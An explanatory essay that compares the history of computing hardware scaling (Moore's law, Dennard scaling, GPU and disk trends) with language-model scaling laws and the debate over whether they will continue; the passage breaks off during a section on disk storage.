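# Past scaling of computing hardware and software as an analogy for scaling language models

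## The argument from computing history and the two kinds of curve it compares

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Training adjusts the model to better predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of writing. ChatGPT and similar systems run on language models. Developers have improved these models in large part by making them bigger and training them on more text, and since 2020 they have had formulas for how much improvement to expect from each increase. Whether the improvement will last is an open question, and a great deal of money depends on the answer. People on both sides argue from the history of computing.

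The best-known regularity in that history is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do its work) doubled about every two years. Disks, networks, camera sensors and displays also improved by large factors over decades, while sceptics kept predicting an end. The argument from this record to language models has five steps:

1. Several measures of computing improved at a fairly steady rate for decades.
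2. The people who predicted an end to the improvement were mostly too early.
3. When one technique stalled, engineers found another.
4. The scaling of language models is the same kind of process.
5. So language models will go on improving, even if one way of improving them stalls.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that language-model scaling is the same kind of process as the past scaling of chips and disks. Without that claim, the hardware record is not evidence about language models.

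Predictions that computer hardware would reach its limits are nearly as old as the commercial computer. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Gene Amdahl (1967) complained that "prophets" had been saying for over a decade that the single computer had reached its limits and that only many machines working together could bring real advances. Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, defended the single processor, and single processors kept getting faster until the 2000s. The prophets were decades too early, but they were largely right about what would follow. When processor speeds finally levelled off, chip makers turned to several processors working side by side.

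### The hopeful and the sceptical versions

In November 2024, Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* gathered reports that the newest large models had disappointed the companies building them. OpenAI's Orion and a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was delayed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and an early believer in scaling, now said the age of scaling was over. Time's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* noted that nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Sutskever's new company had less money and computing power than its rivals and stood to gain if making models larger stopped making them better, while Anthropic needed more powerful models to survive as a business.

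The argument was about pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A month later, in *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) answered the pessimists with a comparison from chips. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the semiconductor industry. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, stalled in the 2000s, but chip makers kept improving performance by putting several processing cores on one chip. Nvidia later joined many chips through better packaging and faster networks. Patel and colleagues argued that pretraining, like clock speed in 2004, was slowing while other ways to improve opened up. For language models, these included synthetic data (training text that models write themselves), reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) and letting a model compute for longer before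 it answers. Each has its own relation between computing power and results, and they argued that the combined gains will continue as Moore's law did for fifty years. As a sign that insiders agreed, they cited spending, including the 400,000 chips that Amazon was preparing for Anthropic.

Half a year later, in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) credited reinforcement learning with the continued progress of models that reason at length, so something like the replacement that the comparison called for had appeared. The spending is weaker evidence, since companies can all be wrong together. Another difficulty is that the stacked total has no unit. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but Patel and colleagues do not specify what a combined law of language-model improvement would measure or how steeply it would rise. Until someone does, it is hard to distinguish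 a continuing law from a series of separate successes.

Sceptics use the same history. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, repeats two objections that he first published in March 2022. The first is that scaling laws measure the prediction of words in a sentence, which is not comprehension. The second is that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature like gravity, and that Moore's law, also an observation, held for decades and then began to slow. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, drew the same parallel in late 2024, but only to recommend some scepticism and debate. A regularity with no physical law behind it may stop, but Moore's law was such a regularity and still lasted for decades. The parallel therefore gives no indication of when language model scaling might stop, and Marcus's 2022 warning came a year before OpenAI released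 GPT-4.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, make the objection about measurement more precise. Scaling laws predict perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, but users care about abilities such as writing a working program. New abilities have so far appeared as models grew, but no formula predicts which ones will appear at the next size, or whether any will. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that trendlines in general contain no clue that they are about to flatten. Processor clock speeds and aircraft speeds both rose for years and then stopped. They attribute this to commercial choices, because raising clock speeds further had become costly and mostly pointless, and aircraft buyers preferred fuel economy.

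A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil (the newsletter's earlier name) objected that processor makers did not simply choose to stop raising clock speeds. Smaller transistors leaked current, and faster chips ran too hot. If physical limits ended the rise, forecasters can look for a corresponding limit on language models and estimate how far away it is. If clock speeds stopped rising because customers no longer wanted faster chips, language model scaling may also stop without an earlier engineering problem to signal it.

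Narayanan and Kapoor also leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond what their training data contain, and they thought in June 2024 that scaling might already be over. Results from later that year count against these views. Patel and colleagues report that GPT-4, using a search tool, had scored 39% in 2023 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI's o1 scored 78%, compared with about 70% for people with doctorates. But o1 computes for longer before it answers, so its score does not refute the narrower claim that size alone would not be enough.

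A November 2025 article in The Conversation, *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?*, takes a milder position. Engineers routinely rely on scaling laws, and modern aerodynamics depends on them, but history doesn't guarantee that a particular law will hold at every size. The article cites a rule of thumb from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each tenfold increase in resources would then raise intelligence by the same amount. Unlike Moore's law, Altman's rule doesn't specify how quickly progress will happen.

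### A trend over time and a return on inputs

Moore's law tracks a measured quantity over time, while a language-model scaling law relates a model's quality to the resources used to build it. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* likewise describes AI scaling laws as relations between a model's performance and inputs such as training data. The two kinds of curve are easy to confuse because both are straight lines on logarithmic axes. A buyer could use Moore's law to predict what two years of waiting would bring, whereas a developer uses a scaling law to predict what a tenfold budget would bring, and the formula predicts no gain from waiting a year with the same budget.

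The formula that started the discussion comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. At OpenAI they trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on web pages to which users of the site Reddit had linked. They then measured each model's loss on pages they had held back. Loss is the error in predicting the next token, and lower is better; they gave it in units called nats. Let $C$ be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, spent in the best proportions on model size and text. They found

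$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant. The relation held while compute rose by eight orders of magnitude. It was not a quirk of one laboratory, either: *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published fits, and nearly all those with this simple shape have an exponent close to 0.05.

With an exponent of 0.05, loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If compute rises by a factor $k$, loss falls by a factor $k^{0.05}$. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) calculates in *The Scaling Paradox* that halving the loss therefore takes $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, times as much compute. This matches the original graph, where loss falls from about 6 to about 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Ord also defines accuracy as one divided by loss, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy wanted. Computer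 scientists generally count a problem as tractable when the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

Turning this into years takes a growth rate. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that training compute had grown about fourfold a year while better algorithms divided the compute needed by about three each year. Together these make a twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. At that pace a millionfold increase takes $\ln(2^{20})/\ln(12)$, or about 5.6 years. With compute growing fourfold and no help from algorithms it would take ten. Smaller cuts in loss come much sooner:

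| Cut in loss | Effective compute needed | Time at 12-fold a year | Time at 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10% | 8.2 times | 10 months | 18 months |
| 20% | 87 times | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 1,048,576 times | 5.6 years | 10 years |

So progress per year can look fast while progress per unit of resource is poor, and Ord thinks both are true of AI. He reads the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He argues that the people who knew these laws best still wanted to spend more because the experiments of 2020 were cheap. Companies could multiply the cost thousands of times and still afford it, and a system able to do a large share of human work would earn back almost any amount spent on it.

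The small exponent also does not settle how quickly language models improve with scale. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before. If the 2020 exponent held throughout, a step of that size lowers loss by only about 19%, yet users could plainly see the difference between one model and the next. Kaplan and colleagues left open how far lower loss would mean better performance on tasks, and they remarked that a smooth curve can hide large qualitative changes. Narayanan and Kapoor object to inferring abilities from loss. If nobody can make that inference, then a slow fall in loss does not imply slow growth in abilities either.

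The simple formula also cannot hold for ever, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law with a floor:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and only the loss above it shrinks as a power of compute. The work treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between settings. OpenAI used a formula with a floor to accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

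A floor on the loss changes how to read Ord's calculation. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, with much uncertainty, that the floor for their text was near 1.7 nats. If so, a loss that has fallen from 6 to 3 nats cannot halve again to 1.5, however much compute is used. The millionfold figure describes a range of loss that small models passed through long ago, and does not estimate the compute needed for the next halving. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that near the floor, the remaining distance to it is the better measure, and that a small reduction in that distance might mean a large gain in quality.

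"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its own formula must break down at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, within a factor of ten either way. (A petaflop/s-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations.) GPT-4 took about 230,000, according to the figure Ord uses. Developers therefore went past the predicted breakdown, but with a different training method, because a revised law from 2022 had a separate term for data and called for far more text.

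Ord's claim that better algorithms lower the constant in front of the law but leave its exponent unchanged also needs correcting. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models of three designs: an LSTM, the type of network that language models commonly used before 2017; an early Transformer, the design that replaced it; and a modern Transformer with later refinements. The two Transformers had nearly the same exponent, as Ord would expect, but the LSTM had a different one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of the modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss and 29 times to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

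They estimate that the change to Transformers and the 2022 rebalancing of model size against data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is a long extrapolation from models of at most 29 million parameters. If they are right, the threefold yearly gain from algorithms is partly a by-product of the fourfold yearly growth in compute, because the best ideas help only at large scale. We could not then expect algorithmic gains to continue at the same pace if compute grew more slowly.

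### The inputs underneath Moore's law

Defenders of the analogy can reply that chips did not improve by the calendar either. Somebody had to build the factories and sell the chips. The usual way to express this is Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If $Q$ is the number of units made so far, unit cost is

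$$c(Q) = c_1 Q^{-\alpha}$$

and the percentage saved at each doubling, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate, is $1 - 2^{-\alpha}$. Take a saving of 20%. Then $2^{-\alpha} = 0.8$, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.32. For cost to halve, cumulative output must grow by a factor of $2^{1/\alpha}$, or about 8.6. This is a return on inputs and contains no dates.

To get a trend over time, add the assumption that cumulative production grows exponentially, $Q(t) = Q_0 e^{gt}$. Substituting it gives

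$$c(t) = c_0\, e^{-\alpha g t}$$

so cost falls by the same percentage every year and halves every $\ln 2/(\alpha g)$ years. If cumulative output doubles yearly and each doubling saves 20%, cost halves about every 3.1 years. A chart of cost against the calendar would be a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody could tell from the chart that production was behind it. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit this conversion to Sahal in 1979. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) likewise treats the two laws as compatible whenever cumulative production grows exponentially.

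The same substitution works for language models. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the 2020 formula has loss falling by about 12% a year, as long as the growth lasts and loss is still far above its floor. The reply is therefore right about the form of the curves, since growing inputs turn either law into a steady trend over time. It is less certain that production drove the trend in chips. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts across 62 technologies. Lafond and colleagues, using 51 technologies, found that Wright's law and a plain exponential trend did about equally well, because production had grown so smoothly that the data could hardly separate them. Lower costs may also have raised production, since cheaper goods sell more. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on fields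 where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

If the reply is right, steady progress over time requires inputs that keep multiplying. Suppose a factory has produced at a constant rate for ten years and continues at that rate. Under a 20% learning rate, it must reach 8.6 times its current cumulative output to halve its cost, which takes another 76 years. The law still holds, but cost falls slowly because cumulative output is no longer multiplying at a steady pace.

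Moving along the curve is harder for language models than for manufactured goods. The input in Wright's law is cumulative production, which grows even if a factory never expands, and customers pay for each unit along the way. A language model's scaling law counts only the compute used to train that model. A developer who spends the same amount on the next model, with the same methods, gets the same loss again. To lower the loss with those methods, the developer has to raise more money before seeing how much the extra compute helps.

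The two exponents, 0.32 for a product with a 20% learning rate and 0.05 for language-model loss, do not show that manufacturing rewards effort six times as well. Cost can in principle fall towards zero, while loss has a floor, and the loss exponent depends on whether one subtracts that floor. If loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold, the exponent is 0.05. Subtracting a floor of 1.7 from both losses raises it to 0.087.

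The choice of unit matters as much. Loss is a logarithmic measure, and its exponential is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. When loss halves from 6 to 3, perplexity falls by a factor of twenty, from about 400 to about 20. The inputs differ as well. Wright counted finished aeroplanes, whereas Kaplan and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, which became cheaper as chips improved. Halving the loss also has no known monetary value, unlike halving a cost, and Ord allows that the financial return may grow much faster than the technical measures.

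### Improving one part of a whole

Even a generous return on inputs may apply to only one component of the thing people want. The standard formula for this case goes back to Amdahl's 1967 defence of the single processor. Suppose a share $P$ of a job can go faster and the rest cannot. If the faster part speeds up by a factor $N$, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-P) + P/N}$$

and as $N$ grows without limit, $S$ approaches $1/(1-P)$, a ceiling that UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a university teaching page, derives for programs that run partly in parallel. The part that stays slow is the bottleneck.

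If writing makes up 40% of a job and a tool makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of its former time, so it goes 1.56 times as fast. Making the writing instantaneous would add little more, because the job would still take 0.6 of its former time and go only 1.67 times as fast.

Amdahl's law limits the hopeful comparison with clock speeds where it seems strongest. Extra cores did replace faster clocks, but only for work that programmers could divide among them. Patel and colleagues cite the law as an obstacle to spreading one training run over several sites, though they add that engineers have proposed ways around it. The law also applies to language models in use. If a model writes a program in a minute but a person needs a day to check it, the checking limits how much time the model can save.

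Amdahl's formula assumes the job stays the same, but jobs often change when part of them becomes faster. With more processors, scientists tend to run larger simulations instead of finishing the old ones sooner, and in a larger simulation the part that runs in parallel usually makes up a larger share of the work. Someone who can write a draft in a tenth of the time may write five and keep the best, provided choosing among them is quick.

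## Transistors and clock speeds

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In 1965 integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon, still competed with components wired together by hand. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components a circuit should hold to make each component as cheap as possible. A piece of silicon and its package cost much the same however many components they hold, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. But every addition raises the chance that a flaw will ruin the whole circuit, so eventually the cost per component rises. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put the number that minimized cost per component at about 50. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years,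 so he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

Moore had little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points, for 1959 to 1964. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) adds that the last point came from a then-unreleased Fairchild product. But Moore checked that the extrapolation was physically possible. Manufacturers could already place components two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 would fit on about a quarter of a square inch. Heat looked more worrying, since a whole computer shrunk to the volume of its components would glow. Moore answered that a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component, and that smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit area.

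By 1975 the forecast had come true, and Moore, now at Intel, asked what had produced the growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the increase since 1959 into three factors:

$$65{,}000 \approx 20 \times 32 \times 100$$

Chips had 20 times the area, and finer lines fit 32 times as many components into a given area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from clever design, which devoted more of the surface to working components and less to wiring and insulation. Moore expected area and line width to keep improving at the same rate, but he thought design could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips left almost no space unused. Area and line width alone had given 640-fold growth in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. By considering each cause separately, Moore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years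 by the end of the decade, which he could not have predicted from the overall trend alone.

The slowdown came sooner than Moore expected. He had counted on charge-coupled devices, a dense new kind of memory chip, for the last gains from design, but they turned out to be sensitive to natural background radiation and failed as memory. By the late 1970s the number of components per chip was doubling every two years, as he had forecast, but from a lower level than he had predicted.

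### How the forecast became a production schedule

Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, popularized the trend in two 1977 magazine articles. He reused Moore's 1975 graph, in which Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what the industry could make and had left 1965 to 1968 blank because no product came close. Noyce omitted this restriction from his caption, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. According to Mollick, chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line.

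The meaning of Moore's law also changed. In 1965 it described the number of components that gave the lowest cost, by the early 1980s it described the density of memory chips, and later people applied it to processor speed. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another, which is partly why it has seemed so accurate.

The rate did hold, though, once the industry settled on a few products and processes. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that density doubled about every 26 months. By then almost all important chips used the same family of transistor designs, and competition from abroad made it dangerous to fall behind. Companies scheduled new products to match the curve, which helped keep the industry on it. For about 25 years the industry also kept a shared roadmap of the techniques it would need.

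Chip makers once expected photolithography, the printing of circuits with light, to stop being useful by the mid-1980s, and some firms spent heavily on replacements. But improvements kept photolithography useful, and manufacturers still rely on it. Asterisk cites a forecast from Paolo Gargini, who chairs the successor to the old roadmap, that it will reach its limits around 2029.

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

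Engineers could follow a schedule for doubling the number of transistors, but computers also became faster because the physics of shrinking transistors was favourable. In a transistor, a voltage on the gate lets current flow or stops it. To switch the transistor, the circuit has to charge the gate, and the time and energy this takes largely determine a chip's speed and heat. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how this time and energy change as a transistor shrinks.

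Suppose the engineer divides every dimension, and every voltage, by the same factor $k$. The US National Academies give 1.4 as the typical value.

1. Length and width both fall by $k$, so the area falls by $k^2$ and $k^2$ times as many transistors fit on the chip.
2. The gate's capacitance $C$, the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it. It changes by $(1/k^2)/(1/k) = 1/k$.
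3. The current $I$ through the transistor also falls by $k$.
4. The time needed to charge the gate is proportional to $CV/I$, where $V$ is the voltage. It falls by $k$, so the clock frequency $f$ can rise by $k$.
5. The power of each transistor is proportional to $CV^2f$, which changes by $(1/k)(1/k^2)(k) = 1/k^2$.
6. Power per transistor and area per transistor have both fallen by $k^2$, so power per unit of chip area stays the same.

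With $k$ at 1.4, each generation doubled the number of transistors and made each one 1.4 times as fast without extra heat, so the whole chip could do about 2.7 times as much switching per second. *Lecture 4* from BGU's VLSI Systems Center presents the same rules as "constant field scaling", because the voltage falls in proportion to the distance across which it acts, so the electric field inside the transistor stays constant.

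The scheme depends on lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the same formulas give a much worse result:

| Change in one generation, $k = 1.4$ | Voltage falls by $k$ | Voltage fixed, clock rises by $k$ | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | unchanged |
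| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | unchanged | 0.7 times |
| Heat per unit area | unchanged | 2 times | 1.4 times |

Engineers had to stop lowering the voltage because transistors never switch off completely. A small current leaks through even when the gate voltage is zero, and it depends exponentially on the threshold voltage $V_T$, at which the transistor turns on:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_T/S}$$

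At room temperature $S$ is at least about 60 millivolts, and it does not shrink with the transistor. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, or the transistor turns on only weakly and switches slowly. In an ideal transistor with a threshold of 0.4 volts, dividing the threshold by 1.4 lowers it to about 0.29 volts and increases the leakage about 80-fold. The insulation under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. In the 1990s engineers began to find that small transistors produced more heat than Dennard's rules predicted.

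Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. They levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz soon afterwards, and Asterisk dates the plateau to 2004. Anyone extrapolating the 1981 to 2000 trend would have expected about 64 gigahertz by 2011.

Narayanan and Kapoor attributed this plateau to commercial choice and their reader attributed it to physics, and each was partly right. No law of physics forbids a clock faster than 3.5 gigahertz, but once the voltage could no longer fall, every increase in speed added heat, and the cooling cost more than the extra speed was worth. There were early signs of the plateau, though not in the chart of clock speeds. Engineers who knew the power formula knew to watch the voltage, and the trouble with leakage appeared years before clock speeds stopped rising.

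*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, the growing number of transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This is a good explanation of the decades when Dennard scaling held, but transistor counts kept rising after the voltage stopped falling. Designers could still add transistors without Dennard scaling, but they could no longer run all of them at full speed all the time.

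### What replaced faster clocks

Chipmakers first replaced increases in clock speed with a second core. The early two-core chips had twice as many components as their one-core predecessors and ran at the same clock speed, so they could do twice the work if programmers could divide it between the cores. But doubling the transistors at a fixed clock and voltage still adds about 40% more heat per unit area, as the last column of the table shows, so chipmakers could not keep adding cores indefinitely either.

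Graphics processors, or GPUs, took the idea further. They contain many simple cores that carry out the same instruction on different data. This suits neural networks, whose main work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and fitted an exponential trend to each measure. For the best chip of each year from 2007 to 2025 (for 64-bit arithmetic, from 2011) they found:

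| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 68.7% | 1.3 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic speed | 41.2% | 2 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.7 years |
| Price at launch | 22.7% | 3.4 years |
| Power | 8.6% | 8.5 years |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 55.4% | 1.6 years |

Dividing the speed trend by the price trend gives a gain in 16-bit speed per dollar of about 37% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

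16-bit speed has grown only a little more slowly than the speed of Intel's desktop processors did in the late 1990s, at the height of Dennard scaling. But the growth came from different sources, some of which can be used only once. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016. Before that, its GPUs worked with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise but take twice the memory. In 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and add a third. The first tensor cores each did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the two changes together raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten. Their trend implies that speed grew about 12,000-fold over 18 years, doubling every 1.3 years. Without that factor of ten, it would have doubled about every 1.75 years.

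The speed gains from lower precision are limited. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, but Nvidia's newest chips already handle 4-bit numbers, which can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is a claim about AI chips that mixes results from 16 bits down to 4. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

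The gains also went more to AI than to scientific simulation, so whether computing has slowed depends on what it is used for. Simulations often need 64-bit precision, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has fallen since 2022 because Nvidia gave the space to the arithmetic that AI uses. The Next Platform (2025) reports that supercomputers fell behind the Moore's law curve many years ago and that catching up would take an enormous investment.

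All these speeds are theoretical maximums, and real programs often have to wait for data from memory. Asterisk reported that the bandwidth of standard memory had grown only 30-fold in twenty years. It described a scenario in which this bottleneck limited growth in training compute to threefold by 2030 and something like GPT-5 arrived in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, though a product name is a poor measure of scale. Asterisk also listed ways engineers might relieve the bottleneck, such as stacking memory chips in layers to give them more connections to the processor. Nvidia had been doing this since 2016. The trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found amounts to roughly a hundredfold rise in bandwidth over 18 years.

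Packaging (the way finished pieces of silicon are mounted and connected) brought another gain. Nvidia's GPUs had nearly reached the largest area that the printing equipment can expose, so in 2024 the company began joining two pieces of silicon to work as one GPU. Smaller pieces also waste less silicon, since a flaw ruins only the piece it falls on. Moore foresaw this in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts, packaged separately and connected.

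Software may also have room to improve. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) sees possible improvements "at the top of the computing stack", the layers of software and design above the transistors. He credits the point to a 2020 paper in *Science* by Charles Leiserson and colleagues. Koomey thinks capturing these gains will require changes in organisation and business models as well as in technology.

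### Whether Moore's law has ended

People in the industry disagree about whether Moore's Law has ended. Digital Trends' *The death of Moore’s Law is finally starting to stink* lists some of their views. Moore said in 2006 that the law would end in the 2020s, and Leiserson said it was over in 2016. Nvidia's chief executive declared it dead in 2022, and Intel's chief executive said the opposite a few days later. Each claim suited the executive's company, since Intel makes its own chips while Nvidia designs chips for others to make. The two may also have been measuring different things.

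The usual measure is the number of transistors on a chip. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that this number has doubled about every two years for more than half a century. Koomey, who has built a new database of processors with colleagues at MIT, disagrees. In October 2026 he published a graph of transistors per CPU (the general-purpose processor in a computer) from 1975 to 2025, comparing each year's average with a line that doubles every two years. He concludes that "Moore's law is definitely slowing".

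The two findings can be reconciled, because a recent slowdown would be easy to miss on a chart of the whole fifty years. Doubling every two years for that long multiplies the transistor count by about 34 million, so the chart has to cover more than seven powers of ten. If the doubling time had lengthened to three years for the last ten, the count would have grown tenfold in that decade instead of 32-fold, and the last point would sit only half a power of ten below the line. But a customer who had planned on 32-fold growth would have less than a third of what they expected. Koomey also uses newer data and compares the trend directly with a two-year doubling, so that work is the better evidence on recent years.

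Moore's law may have ended long ago if it is judged by cost, Moore's original criterion. Asterisk, using estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation of chips, and has risen since. This is one firm's estimate, and manufacturers do not publish their costs, but it is consistent with how much they spend. By 2021 a leading chip factory could cost $20 billion, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to invest $100 billion in three years. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which is a weaker claim than Moore's that each component would become cheaper.

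Progress in on-chip memory has slowed sharply. Processors keep the data they are working on in small, fast memory cells made of transistors, and these cells have shrunk much less than the transistors used for calculation. TSMC and Intel both claim about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their newest generation, an improvement of less than 20% over several years.

The trend in energy per operation looks much better. Our World in Data cites research that the energy used for a computation halved every 1.5 years over sixty years, and the best GPUs have improved their 16-bit speed per watt at nearly the same pace. But this comparison overstates the GPUs' progress, because Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the years before 2016, so part of the energy saving comes from doing less precise arithmetic.

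A forecast from late 2021, which its author graded four years later, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The essay argued against the common view that chips were about to hit a wall. Transistor density had grown exponentially for fifty years, and under the industry's roadmap, which ran to 2028, GPUs could still become about 20 times as dense. The essay also argued that AI performance would rise with density, that new kinds of memory could replace the old ones, and that rich companies could buy far more chips.

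The author's review of transistor density is fairly pessimistic. The densest chips on sale had only about 35% more transistors per unit area than the densest of 2021, whereas doubling every two years would have quadrupled the number. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the 2021 chip was ahead of the trend and a new generation was already in production. But the roadmap had also slipped, with a wire spacing once planned for 2028 delayed to 2033. There had been little news of most of the promising new memory technologies, and the author admitted to underestimating how often such inventions fail.

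The prediction about money came true, and AI hardware improved so fast that the author could no longer tell how much density had contributed. The review attributes part of the gain to devoting more of each chip to matrix arithmetic. Someone who trusted the essay would have correctly expected far more computing power for AI, but would have overestimated how much of it denser chips could supply.

The history of chips is good evidence that progress can outlast the technique that started it, but weaker evidence that the replacement will help with everything the old technique did. Faster clocks sped up almost every program, whereas tensor cores speed up matrix arithmetic. A successor to pretraining might likewise improve performance on some tasks and not others. Engineers could also identify voltage as the weak point of Dennard scaling, because its rules followed from the physics of the transistor.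 A language-model scaling law is only fitted to results, so it does not identify the mechanism that would fail first. Language models also depend directly on chips, and part of the recent growth in training compute came from lower precision and specialised units. Developers cannot count on getting those gains again.

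## Disk storage and memory

Hard disks improved about as fast as chips for several decades, then slowed much more sharply than chips did. A hard disk stores data on spinning platters coated with a thin magnetic film. A head just above the surface writes data by magnetising small patches of the film in one of two directions, and reads it by detecting those directions. The usual measure of progress is areal density, the number of bits per square inch. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch, and modern drives store more than a trillion.

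The price of a byte fell as density rose, because a drive needs much the same platters, heads and motor however many bits it holds. Doubling the density roughly halved the cost of storing a byte, and competition forced manufacturers to pass the saving on. People call the rise in density Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. For several decades density grew by nearly 40% a year on average, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *The Billion-Dollar Bet on the Future of Magnetic Storage*. That average, a doubling about every two years, includes a burst around 2000, when density nearly doubled every year. By early 2019 growth had slowed to about 10% a year, a doubling every seven years.

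### Why bits became hard to shrink

Until the slowdown, engineers kept finding new techniques. Early heads read data with a coil. Passing bits induced a voltage in the coil, and smaller bits induced a weaker voltage. In the 1990s IBM introduced heads whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, and then a much more sensitive version that uses an effect called giant magnetoresistance. These heads could read far smaller bits. In 2005 Toshiba began selling drives that used perpendicular recording, in which bits stand upright in the film instead of lying flat as they had before. This let engineers pack them more tightly. The Japanese engineer Shun-ichi Iwasaki had demonstrated the advantage in 1976.

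But density was approaching a limit that comes from heat. The film consists of tiny magnetic grains, and each bit covers a group of them. Heat constantly jostles the grains, and now and then it flips one. The average time before a grain flips is

$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{KV/k_BT}$$

where $V$ is the grain's volume, $K$ measures how strongly the material resists flipping, $k_BT$ is the typical energy of heat at temperature $T$, and $\tau_0$ is about a nanosecond. If $KV$ is 40 times $k_BT$, the grain lasts about seven and a half years. Halve its volume, and it lasts about half a second.

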